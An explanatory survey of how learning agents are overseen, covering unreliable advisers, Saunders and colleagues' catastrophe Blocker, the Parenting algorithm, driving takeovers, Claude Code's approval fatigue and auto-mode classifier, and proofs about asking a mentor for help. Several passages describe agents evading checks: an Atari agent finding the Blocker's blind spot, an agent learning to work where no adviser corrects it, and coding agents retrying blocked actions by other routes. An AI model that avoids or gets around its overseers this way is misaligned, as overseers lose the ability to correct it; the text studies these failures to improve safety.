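A single number is too crude for many real overseers, because the formula treats each label as independent evidence. Suppose an overseer with a spider phobia marks "pick up the spider" as wrong five times, and the agent has set C at 0.8. The formula then gives the action only about one chance in 1,000 of being right. But all five labels came from the same fear, so they are hardly better evidence than one. Similarly, a mother who shouts "stop" five times has given one warning. The agent should give more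 weight to a second person who has no phobia. C also doesn't reflect how an overseer's reliability varies by subject, though someone may judge ledges well and bowls badly.

### Learning from bad advice

An agent that doesn't know how good its overseer is could follow advice at first and gradually stop. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) does this by adding the advice to the agent's own estimates with a weight that shrinks to zero during training. This lets the agent learn faster from good advice without lasting damage from bad advice. In the paper's experiments, agents with a bad adviser still found the best policy.

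Reducing the signal's weight on a schedule works where an agent can recover from its mistakes, but it suits irreversible errors poorly. An agent that has followed bad advice off a ledge will not benefit from ignoring that advice later. The weight also shrinks whatever situation the agent is in, so the agent would already have stopped using advice in a situation like that of an infant in slippery shoes, who goes back to taking it.

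Other agents learn to avoid places where they expect bad advice. *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (2018) considers an agent whose adviser forces it to take a poor action in one state. Suppose the agent could earn 5 points in a hall or 10 in a kitchen, but its adviser always makes it take an action in the kitchen that earns only 2. An agent trained with Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, values the kitchen at 10 because that is what the best action there would earn, so it keeps going in and earning 2. An agent that learns from the actions it really takes values the kitchen at 2 and goes to the hall.

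The agent that goes to the hall is better at coping with a bad adviser. But if the adviser was right and the agent's reward left out a danger in the kitchen, the agent will have learned to do its work where nobody corrects it. It can't use the reward alone to tell whether the adviser is bad or right, because the advice lowers its reward in both cases.

### Anxious overseers

Overseers can also err consistently, raising too many alarms if they are anxious or too few if they are careless. In the off-switch example, suppose an anxious overseer stops every bad action but also 80% of good ones. Waiting for this overseer is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is still better than doing nothing. If a careless overseer allows every good action but also 60% of bad ones, waiting is worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which is worse than doing nothing. The careless overseer makes fewer mistakes, 30% against 40%, but the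 anxious one is the better choice here because a bad action does more harm than a good one does good.

However, the anxious overseer's warnings contain little information. They are only 1.25 times as likely before a bad action as before a good one, so a "stop" should lower the agent's belief that an action is good only from 0.50 to 0.44. This overseer's rare "go" is extremely informative, because it never comes before a bad action. An agent that knew its overseer was anxious should therefore rely on a "go" and give little weight to a "stop".

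It is not clear that infants do this. Nimphy and colleagues expected the opposite, that infants of anxious parents would respond more strongly to fearful expressions, because they see such expressions often and may come to notice threat signals more than safety signals. In an earlier study they cite, parents with social phobia showed more signs of threat than other parents when a stranger approached their infant. These infants may therefore receive more false alarms, at an age when they have few other adults to compare their parents with.

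The direct evidence is limited. Only two research groups in Nimphy and colleagues' review used clinical interviews to diagnose the parents, and three of the reviewed papers draw on the same group of 122 Dutch infants. Children of parents with an anxiety disorder are up to three times more likely than other children to develop one, but this does not show that they learned it from their parents' faces. According to twin studies, genes account for roughly 30 to 50% of the variation in anxiety. An infant who is wary of strangers may have inherited the tendency, learned it from watching a parent, or both.

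Parents who are not anxious can also misjudge what their infants need. In *Ensuring Safety and Providing Challenge*, Ishak, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph asked the mothers and fathers of 34 infants aged 11 months to set a ramp to the steepest slope they thought their infant could crawl down safely, and then to the steepest they thought it would attempt. Most parents expected their infant to attempt slopes beyond its ability. In Adolph and colleagues' study, experienced crawlers tried slopes 10 degrees beyond their limit on only 15% of trials. Those infants were a month older, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests some parents underestimate how careful a crawling infant is.

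False alarms are hard to correct if the learner always obeys them. An infant that stays away from a harmless dog whenever its father looks frightened never finds out that the dog is harmless. Likewise, an agent that obeys every "stop" collects no evidence about which ones were unnecessary, so its estimate of C cannot improve. It could test a few warnings where a mistake would do little harm, such as those about toys, or ask a second overseer. But an overseer who worries too much about toys may be right about ledges, and the agent cannot safely test the warnings about ledges.

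## Overseers who approve or block actions during training

Blocking dangerous actions protects an agent even when it misses a danger or gives too little weight to a warning. But reinforcement learning can take millions of steps, and an overseer has to watch them. Most research on intervention therefore aims to get the same protection with less watching.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) aimed to train an agent without a single catastrophe. They let the overseer decide which actions are catastrophic, meaning unacceptable even at the start of training. For example, a car that is learning to drive may go too slowly, but it must not hit a pedestrian.

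Their method has three stages. First, a person watches the agent play a slowed-down video game. At each step the agent proposes an action, and the person either allows it or blocks it by substituting a safe one, in which case the agent receives a penalty. Next, the researchers pause the game and train a neural network, the Blocker, to predict which actions the person would block. Finally, the Blocker replaces the person and the game runs at full speed.

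A Blocker that stops a harmless action only slows the agent's learning, while one that misses a catastrophe defeats the purpose. Saunders and colleagues therefore made it block anything even slightly suspicious, and relaxed it only as far as the agent needed to learn the game. Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so they chose one for each game:

| Game | Chosen catastrophe | Catastrophes with oversight |
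|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | About 1 in 10,000 frames, against 50 without oversight |

Two of the researchers acted as overseers, for about four and a half hours per game. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The overseers' job was fairly easy because a player can avert all of these catastrophes at the last moment, for example by moving the paddle up. Stopping the agent from losing a point in Pong would have been much harder, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier.

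Comparison agents received a large penalty for each catastrophe but were never blocked from causing one. They caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but never stopped altogether. In Pong, this was due to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old lessons as it learns new ones. Even after an agent mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. Agents stopped attempting catastrophic actions only when the researchers switched off learning and made them always take their preferred action. An agent that keeps learning therefore needs the Blocker permanently, because it may forget the overseer's warnings.

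### How the Blocker failed

In Road Runner, a coyote chases the bird that the agent controls. If the agent dies at the right moment on the first level, it repeats part of that level and earns more points than it would on the harder second level. An early Blocker mostly prevented these deaths for 16 million frames. The agent then learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker failed to prevent these deaths, presumably because this position looked unlike the others. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

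The agent tried actions partly at random and repeated those that earned points, which amounts to a search for the Blocker's mistakes. It could get past the Blocker this way without understanding it. A Blocker can therefore perform well on recorded examples and still fail against an agent that earns points from its errors.

The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker and spent 20 minutes correcting labels. After retraining, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A few human mistakes seem to have caused most of the deaths. In Pong, where the catastrophe was simpler, the same Blocker prevented every catastrophe by several other agents, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

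Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here C is the total time the person spends watching, t is the time needed to judge one observation, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. The ratio ρ is the number of observations the person must watch for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C was about 4.4 hours.

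As the agent learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, the person would have had to watch continuously for about 110 days to collect the same 120 examples. The researchers estimate that it would take at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms.

The formula implies that the safer an agent already is, the longer a person must watch it to teach a Blocker about the remaining dangers. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them. They also suggest letting the person take breaks while the agent is on familiar ground, but then something has to call the person back before every new kind of catastrophe.

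### The Parenting algorithm

In *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019), the agent itself stops in unfamiliar surroundings, shows its overseer, called the parent, what it might do, and waits for an evaluation. This makes the algorithm the closest match to social referencing in this literature.

In the gridworlds, the agent's local situation consists of the four cells next to it. If the agent has already asked for guidance f times in the same local situation, it asks again with probability p^f, where p is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.

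| Earlier queries in this situation (f) | Chance of asking if p = 0.5 | Chance of asking if p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.90 |

The agent always asks the first time. An agent with p = 0.5 soon becomes independent. Once it has asked three times, it acts alone an average of seven times before it asks again. An agent with p = 0.99 hardly becomes more independent. The rule does not depend on how dangerous the situation is, so the designer has to choose a high p wherever a mistake could be irreversible.

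When the agent asks, it proposes two different actions drawn from its current policy. The parent can choose one, accept either, or reject both. If the parent rejects both, the agent proposes another pair. This meets the basket-weaving test better than a demonstration does, because the agent presents its own ideas and the parent evaluates them. In social referencing, however, a mother's expression is about an object rather than an action.

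The agent stores each answer and uses it to adjust its policy. If the parent prefers action a to action b in state s, the training loss for that answer is

L = −log [ π(a | s) / (π(a | s) + π(b | s)) ]

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Training changes the policy to make the loss smaller. Suppose the agent would step into water with probability 0.3 and turn left with probability 0.1, and the parent prefers turning left. The fraction is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so the loss is about 1.39. If training changes the probabilities to 0.02 and 0.38, the fraction rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to about 0.05.

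Frye and Feige call this direct policy learning. The loss contains no reward, so the agent cannot gain by collecting praise in the way the robot pacing with the cup did. The agent also has no reason to try the water to find out whether the parent was right.

The parent also gives feedback after the agent has acted without asking. The agent sometimes records what it does, and the parent later compares two recorded clips that start in the same state. These comparisons use the same loss as feedback given before an action.

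### Deaths during training

Frye and Feige tested the algorithm in a gridworld where the agent had to reach a goal without falling into water. Each fall ended the attempt, and the agent then started again. They trained 1,000 agents with each method until the agents had learned the best policy, and report these averages:

| Method | Deaths in training | Queries before acting | Comparisons of recorded clips |
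|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | None | None |
| Direct policy learning alone | 47 | None | 51 |
| Lax parenting (p = 0.5) | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Conservative parenting (p = 0.99) | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

Agents that used direct policy learning alone asked their parent 51 questions and died an average of 47 times. Agents with conservative parenting asked almost as many questions, 49, but died less than once on average. The parent's effort was about equal in both cases, so nearly all of the improvement came from asking before acting instead of afterwards.

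With an average of 0.6 deaths, about 45% of the agents died at least once if the deaths were spread across the runs as rare, independent accidents usually are. That would be a poor record if the first death were final. The parent never approved a fatal step, so these deaths must have happened when the agent did not ask the parent. The agent could have asked in the same situation before and still not know about the water, because the parent compares only two of the four possible moves at a time.

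The parent was also a program that knew the rewards and always answered perfectly, and Frye and Feige acknowledge that future tests should relax this assumption. Gu and colleagues note that research on safe robots often neglects the possibility that people give wrong safety signals. A parent who was wrong 5% of the time would make two or three mistakes in 49 answers. Some would be harmless, but one wrong answer at the water's edge could be fatal, and the agent would also learn from it.

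Frye and Feige tested the algorithm on several other safety problems, including one in which the supervisor was absent. In one set of gridworlds, the agent had to move a box without pushing it irreversibly into a corner. Agents that had already practised with a parent in similar gridworlds needed fewer queries in new ones.

### Learning to outperform the parent

A parent who judges one action at a time may reject a good move because its benefit comes later. Frye and Feige address this with "maturation", in which the parent judges longer and longer clips. The agent first learns from clips of one action. Once that policy has settled, the agent records clips of two actions, choosing the first action with a new policy and the second with the one-action policy. It then moves on to clips of three actions, and so on.

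The order matters because the parent must be able to see the benefit within the clip. In chess, a parent who can see only one move ahead might mark down the last move in a clip if it prepared a checkmate two moves later. The agent therefore ends each clip with a move the parent can appreciate, and learns which earlier moves lead to it.

Frye and Feige tested this in a small garden where the agent had to water dry plants. The parent's own policy was to walk clockwise around the garden, which watered about two plants in ten steps. An agent trained on rewards watered more than five. When maturation extended to clips of four actions, the parented agent came close to the best possible result, although the parent's own policy never changed. Frye and Feige also proved that maturation eventually finds the best policy if actions have predictable results, the parent's feedback is perfect and each stage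 finishes before the next begins.

The agent needed 1,000 queries at each clip length, or 4,000 in total for one small garden. Feedback on a clip also comes only after the agent has acted, so maturation can make an agent more skilful than its overseer without making it safe for the agent to discover a new move at the edge of a drop.

### Takeovers in driving and robotics

Recent work has moved from gridworlds to cars and robots. In these systems, the overseer usually takes control for a while instead of choosing between two proposed actions, and the agent learns from the difference between what it was about to do and what the overseer did.

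Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained a driving agent with a person who could take over. Whenever the person did so, the agent gave the person's action a value of 1 and its own rejected action a value of −1. It then spread these values to similar situations where nobody had intervened. In simulation, the agent had about 32 collisions during training, while three ordinary reinforcement-learning methods had between 7,000 and 46,000.

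The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the ordinary agents trained for a million steps and the supervised one for 50,000. Per step, the supervised agent had about one-twelfth as many collisions as the best ordinary agent. The overseer was in control for about 30% of its training. A person who drove for all 50,000 steps still had 23 collisions, so much of the remaining risk may have come from the overseer's own limits.

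The researchers then trained a real vehicle on campus roads in under three hours, with a driver ready to take over. The driver had to intervene more often when pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles appeared halfway through, but by the end the vehicle could complete its route alone.

Overseers often take over too late. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) trains a driving system on records of real takeovers and adds versions in which the correction starts earlier, so that the system doesn't learn to copy the dangerous driving that came before the person reacted. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) shows people the agent's predicted path to give them more warning before they decide whether to take over. If they take over, the agent also applies the correction to the states it was predicted to reach next.

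### Agents that learn when to request a takeover

In all three of these driving systems, the person decides when to step in and so must keep watching. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), the agent learns to predict when its overseer would want to take over. The overseer watches the first two drives and corrects the agent. After that, the agent scores each action it considers. Training pushes the score towards 1 if the action differs clearly from the expert's and towards −1 if it matches. High scores also spread to the moments before a mistake, so the agent can request help before making it.

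This differs from asking for help when several models disagree, as Hoque and colleagues' robots do. In one simulated drive, the car in front suddenly turned right. The expert thought the agent needed help, but the models agreed with one another, so it would not have asked. On a curve the agent had already mastered, the models disagreed, and it would have asked for help it didn't need.

With 2,000 steps of expert supervision, Cai and colleagues' agent reached its destination in 82% of test drives. Agents trained with Hoque and colleagues' method succeeded in 58%, and the expert in 84%. When the researchers stopped high scores from spreading to earlier moments, their agent's success rate fell to 57%, which suggests that anticipating mistakes was important. But the expert was a trained network that always responded promptly, and no people took part.

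In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), twenty participants supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking photographs of objects it had detected. The robot had learned from simulated missions to ask for help when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to improve matters. It sent an average of 10.7 alerts in ten minutes, compared with 17.0 under a simple rule that triggered an alert when the robot got stuck or stopped covering new ground. It also explored about 14% more area, and participants reported a lower workload than when they received no alerts.

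Most of the triggers for asking that researchers have tried leave out the second condition, that help is likely to be useful. This condition saves the overseer from questions they can't answer. However, Jiang and colleagues measured usefulness by the area explored, and a robot that applied the same rule to danger might stay silent when nobody knew what to do. A robot at a possible ledge should stop even if asking won't help.

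Another way to save human attention is to automate the helper. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm on five tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. A scheduler learned when to leave the arm to its own policy and when to hand control to one of two automatic helpers. One steered the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and the other followed a program written for the task. People controlled 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54% for an established method that relies on a human operator. The trained arm succeeded in 90% of attempts, compared with 84% for the established method.

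The helpers and people together still controlled 56% of the steps, so the arm did not need less help overall. The arm learned nothing useful on the two tasks where the researchers removed the task program, so engineers had moved much of the human work to before training. The 0.77% also counts only the steps a person controlled, not the time someone spent standing by to take over in an emergency.

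### The overseer's attention

All these methods rely on an overseer who pays attention when it matters. The best evidence on whether people do comes from coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on a user's computer. These agents have already finished training, but many require the user's approval before each risky command, so their users do much the same job as Saunders and colleagues' overseers.

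Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission requests, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. The company calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people stop looking closely at what they approve.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most commands are safe, so Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

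The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its agent can run with fewer interruptions. But independent studies also find that people rarely read such requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read them carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" option just to stop them appearing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents mishandling files. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do.

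The time needed to check requests helps explain why people stop reading them. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a user takes 10 seconds to check each request. The user will read for almost three hours, on average, to see one dangerous command. If they catch 13.6% of the dangerous commands, they will spend about 20 hours for each one they stop. Saunders and colleagues found the same problem with ρ, where each catch requires more attention as danger becomes rarer.

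Asking fewer and better questions may help. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented but only 3% of individual commands. Some of this difference must come from taste, since people have more reasons to dislike a plan than to refuse a command. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic also reported 84% fewer requests for approval when Claude Code could act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area where its commands can do little damage. The sandbox protects users only if someone has set it up correctly.

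Anthropic's other answer resembles the Blocker. In March 2026, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode in which a classifier checks risky actions in the user's place. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of the agent going beyond what its user wanted, it missed 17%, though with so few cases the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

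When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to finish its task. This is useful if the alternative is safe, but each new attempt is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake. If an agent tried three dangerous routes and each had an independent 11% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 30% of the time. Anthropic limits this risk by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

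Anthropic's classifier is a language model that follows written rules, whereas Saunders and colleagues' Blocker learned by imitating a person's decisions. Imitation would work badly if the overseers were tired. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A Blocker trained on the decisions of people who approve 97% of requests would learn to approve almost everything, including most of the dangerous commands they missed.

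## What can be guaranteed when an agent may ask for help

Saunders and colleagues' Blocker and the supervised driving systems have measured safety records, but these cover only the situations tested. Learning theorists try to prove limits on an agent's risk in advance, for every environment that meets certain conditions. They also want the agent to need its overseer less over time.

### Why a good average is not enough

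An agent with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe at each step avoids catastrophe on 99.9% of steps on average, but its chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one is about 37% (0.999^1000).

The usual goal in learning theory, an average loss per step that shrinks towards zero as the number of steps T grows, is too weak here, even if designers make the agent more careful the longer it has to run. The table shows the chance that such an agent avoids catastrophe for its whole run:

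| Steps (T) | Risk per step of 1/√T | Risk per step of 1/T | Risk per step of 1/T^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | Practically 0 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically 0 | 37% | 99.9% |

The risk per step falls towards zero in all three columns, so all three agents would pass the usual test, but only the agent in the last column becomes safer over its whole run.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore judges an agent by its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. At each step t, the agent sees an input x_t, a list of numbers describing its situation. It either picks an action y_t or queries a mentor, who shows the action they would take. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability that the action avoids catastrophe at that step, given that there has been none so far. The agent's chance of avoiding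 catastrophe throughout is the product of all the payoffs.

The agent never sees these payoffs. A driver who gets home safely knows there was no crash, but not whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million. The agent can therefore learn only from the mentor's answers.

Regret is the difference between two products, each taken over all T steps:

R_T = ∏ μ_t(x_t, π^m(x_t)) − ∏ μ_t(x_t, y_t)

Here π^m is the mentor's policy, so π^m(x_t) is what the mentor would do at step t. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 0.98 and the agent with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.03. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. An agent set up for a longer run is more careful from the start, though a longer run does not undo earlier mistakes.

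Low regret doesn't make an agent safe if its mentor is unsafe. A mentor with a 0.01% risk per step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps safely, and an agent with zero regret would do no better. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid the application if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe.

### Borrowing advice from similar situations

An agent that rarely asks must reuse old answers in new situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that this works when the situations are similar, a condition they call local generalisation:

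|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here x is the current situation, and x′ is another situation, such as one the agent has already asked about. The left side is the difference in safety, in situation x, between the action the mentor would take there, π^m(x), and the action the mentor would take in x′, π^m(x′). On the right, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations, and L is a constant that limits how quickly advice borrowed from x′ can become dangerous as that distance grows.

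For example, suppose a mentor has shown a robot that it can step down a 10 cm drop, and the robot now faces a 10.5 cm drop. If L is 0.02 per centimetre, stepping down is at most one percentage point riskier than whatever the mentor would do there.

The mentor may act differently in similar situations. At some height the mentor will switch from stepping down to staying put, and just above that height the borrowed advice will be wrong. The condition requires only that a wrong choice this close to the switch be almost as safe as the right one. Without a condition of this kind, every departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that an agent that rarely asks for help cannot then avoid all such mistakes, even with some mentors whose policies are easy to learn.

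### When asking rarely leads to catastrophe

Even with local generalisation, an agent can't always be safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if an agent asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe while the agent is almost certain to cause one. This holds even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of inputs in advance.

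The proof uses an environment made of many small, unrelated problems. Inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is always safe. The other carries a small risk, which is greatest in the middle of the section and zero at its edges. Because both actions are safe at the edges, knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent predict the safe action in the next.

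In a run of a million steps with 10,000 sections and L = 1, the wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe, and 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that asks 1,000 times knows nothing about at least 9,000 of the sections. About 900,000 steps fall in those sections, and the agent guesses wrongly on about half of them. After these 450,000 small risks, its chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor is never in any danger.

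The number of sections must be between the number of queries and the number of steps. If there were fewer sections than queries, the agent could ask about every section. If there were a million sections, each mistake would be so mild that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

### When the mentor can be learned

The mentor in this proof follows no pattern, since a separate coin toss could decide the safe action in each section. Real mentors are usually more predictable. For their positive result, Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that the agent knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn.

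They use two standard measures of simplicity. The first, VC dimension, is the largest number of situations for which the set contains a policy for every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For example, suppose the set contains the policies "step down if the drop is lower than h", one for each height h. Some of these policies allow a 10 cm drop and others forbid it, but none forbids a 10 cm drop and allows a 20 cm one. The VC dimension is therefore 1, compared with 10,000 in the environment with 10,000 sections.

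The second measure, Littlestone dimension, is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner by choosing the situations it faces. It is infinite for the height policies, because the opponent can always pick a drop higher than any the mentor has accepted and lower than any the mentor has refused.

If the Littlestone dimension is finite, the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both approach zero for any sequence of inputs. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also be random enough that an opponent can't keep choosing them from a tiny range.

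One of the algorithm's two parts is a version of Hedge, a standard learning method that gives each candidate policy a weight. On a few randomly chosen steps, the agent asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently. On other steps, it picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights and considers the action that policy recommends.

Before taking that action, the agent looks for the nearest situation in which the mentor has shown the same action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks. Suppose the mentor has stepped down an 8 cm drop and refused a 12 cm one, and the agent accepts precedents within 1 cm. At 8.5 cm, the agent may step down without asking. At 11.5 cm, it must ask before stepping down, even though it has already asked about the 12 cm drop. Many of the novelty triggers tested on robots lack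 this safeguard because they measure whether a situation is familiar, not whether the proposed action has a precedent.

A later version by Plaut and colleagues shows how the two parts work together. Suppose a run lasts a million steps, a single number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, and L is 1. Suppose also that the mentor is so simple that a learner shown every answer would make at most one mistake. The agent asks at random on about 32,000 steps, or one in 32, so it may make about 32 mistakes on average instead of one. But it acts alone only within 0.001 of a suitable precedent, so each mistake adds at most 0.001 to its risk. Overall, it is at most about three percentage points more likely than the mentor to cause a catastrophe.

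Without the distance check, any of those 32 mistakes could be fatal. If the agent had only the distance check, it could make a mild mistake on every step, and a 0.001 risk of catastrophe at each of a million steps would make catastrophe almost certain.

### Earning reward without resets

An agent that avoids catastrophe may still achieve nothing. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can also earn high reward in an environment without resets, where its actions affect which states it meets later. Plaut, Zhu and Russell had left this question open.

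The mentor and the agent start in the same state, each follows its own trajectory, and their total rewards are compared. In the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent that went to Hell while its mentor went to Heaven would lose about one point per step for the rest of the run.

Surprisingly, the algorithm needs no changes. An agent can avoid one particular catastrophe by doing nothing useful. But this agent's guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, because the agent never sees the payoffs. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that represent the chance of reaching particular states. An agent that does well under all of these payoffs must reach much the same states as its mentor.

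The agent's shortfall in reward has two parts. The agent may end up in worse states than the mentor, and it may take worse actions in the states it reaches. If its regret from catastrophes, summed over T steps, is at most δ for every allowed payoff function, its total shortfall in reward is at most (T + 1)δ. With δ = 0.02 and 10,000 steps, it loses at most about 200 of a possible 10,000 points. δ shrinks as T grows, so the average loss per step approaches zero.

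This result also requires that an action borrowed from a similar state lead to similar next states. The agent needs no reward signal, since it learns everything from the mentor. But for the same reason, the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will ever do better than the mentor.

### A mentor who is safe but rarely right

An agent can outperform its mentor if it also knows how rewards work and starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves this for environments with finitely many states, including traps, which permanently reduce the reward the agent can earn.

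The mentor must be what Kosoy calls "sane", meaning that it never enters a trap and has at least some small chance of taking the best action in every state. A mentor who took the best action one time in 20 would qualify, as long as the other 19 actions were not traps.

The agent regularly picks a hypothesis at random, according to how probable it now seems, and works out the best action under that hypothesis. It then checks the action against every hypothesis it still considers possible. If the mentor would never take the action under even one of them, the action might lead to a trap, so the agent delegates the step to the mentor. If the mentor would sometimes take the action under all of them, it must be safe, provided the true hypothesis is among them.

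Suppose a robot wants to use the left-hand door. Under two of its three remaining hypotheses, the mentor sometimes uses that door, but under the third the mentor never does. The robot delegates to the mentor, and if the mentor uses the left-hand door, the robot can rule out the third hypothesis and use that door without delegating from then on.

The number of delegations is limited because each one is expected to give the agent information about which hypothesis is true, and there is a limited amount to learn from a finite list of hypotheses. The agent also drops hypotheses that become very improbable, since otherwise a remote possibility could keep it delegating. This adds a small risk that it will drop the true one.

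Let H be roughly the number of future steps the agent cares about. Kosoy's limit on delegations grows as H^(1/4) and the limit on total regret as H^(3/4). For H = 10,000, these are 10 delegations and a total regret of 1,000 points, before multiplying by constants that depend on the problem and grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, the regret limit is multiplied by at least 1,000, so it is no better than the worst possible result until H reaches about a trillion.

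### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) replaces the short list with an infinite one, which can include every environment a computer could simulate. The agent assigns a probability to each model of the world. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result among them.

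Suppose an agent must either cross a bridge or walk round, and its three most probable models have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.08:

| Policy | First model (0.70) | Second model (0.20) | Third model (0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the bridge | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Walk round | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With β = 0.85, the agent considers only the first two models and crosses, because the worst case is 0.8 for crossing and 0.5 for walking round. With β = 0.95, it also considers the third, in which the bridge collapses, so it walks round, even though crossing is worth more on average.

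The agent also estimates how much reward its mentor would get, and is more likely to let the mentor act when that estimate is much higher than the agent's own worst case. If every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the agent always lets the mentor act.

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem covers events that have never happened. If β is high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event, although the mentor might be. The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before the event, this model and the true model make the same predictions, so its probability never falls relative to the true model's. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it under consideration, which makes the worst-case value of causing the event zero.

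The probability that the agent breaks the precedent is at most (1 − β)/(c·w), where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the zero-reward model's probability relative to the true model's. With w = 0.01, c = 0.1 and β = 0.999999, the probability is at most one in 1,000.

Designers don't have to define the event or recognise it when it happens, which is an advantage over relying on an overseer to block dangerous actions. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor may never cause some complicated failure by accident, but still fail to recognise that an agent is heading towards it. However, the theorem applies equally to harmless new events, so an agent pessimistic enough never to cause the first explosion might also never be the first to light a stove.

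Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor would from the same position, and that its probability of asking for help approaches zero. The agent can do better than its mentor if, for example, the mentor tosses a coin between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.5, because the agent learns to favour the first. But the proofs give no limit on how long this takes, and nobody could run the general version of the agent, because it would have to compare far too many models.

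| | Kosoy | Cohen and Hutter | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | On a finite list, with finitely many states | On an infinite list of models | Infinitely many states, with similar results in similar states |
| The mentor | Avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally | Has a policy on a known list | Has a fixed policy from a learnable set |
| Reward | Approaches the best possible | At least matches the mentor's from the same position | Approaches the mentor's from the start |
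| Queries | Limited in number | Probability approaches zero at an unknown rate | Share of steps approaches zero at a known rate |
| Main obstacle | Too many hypotheses | Too much computation | Too many dimensions |

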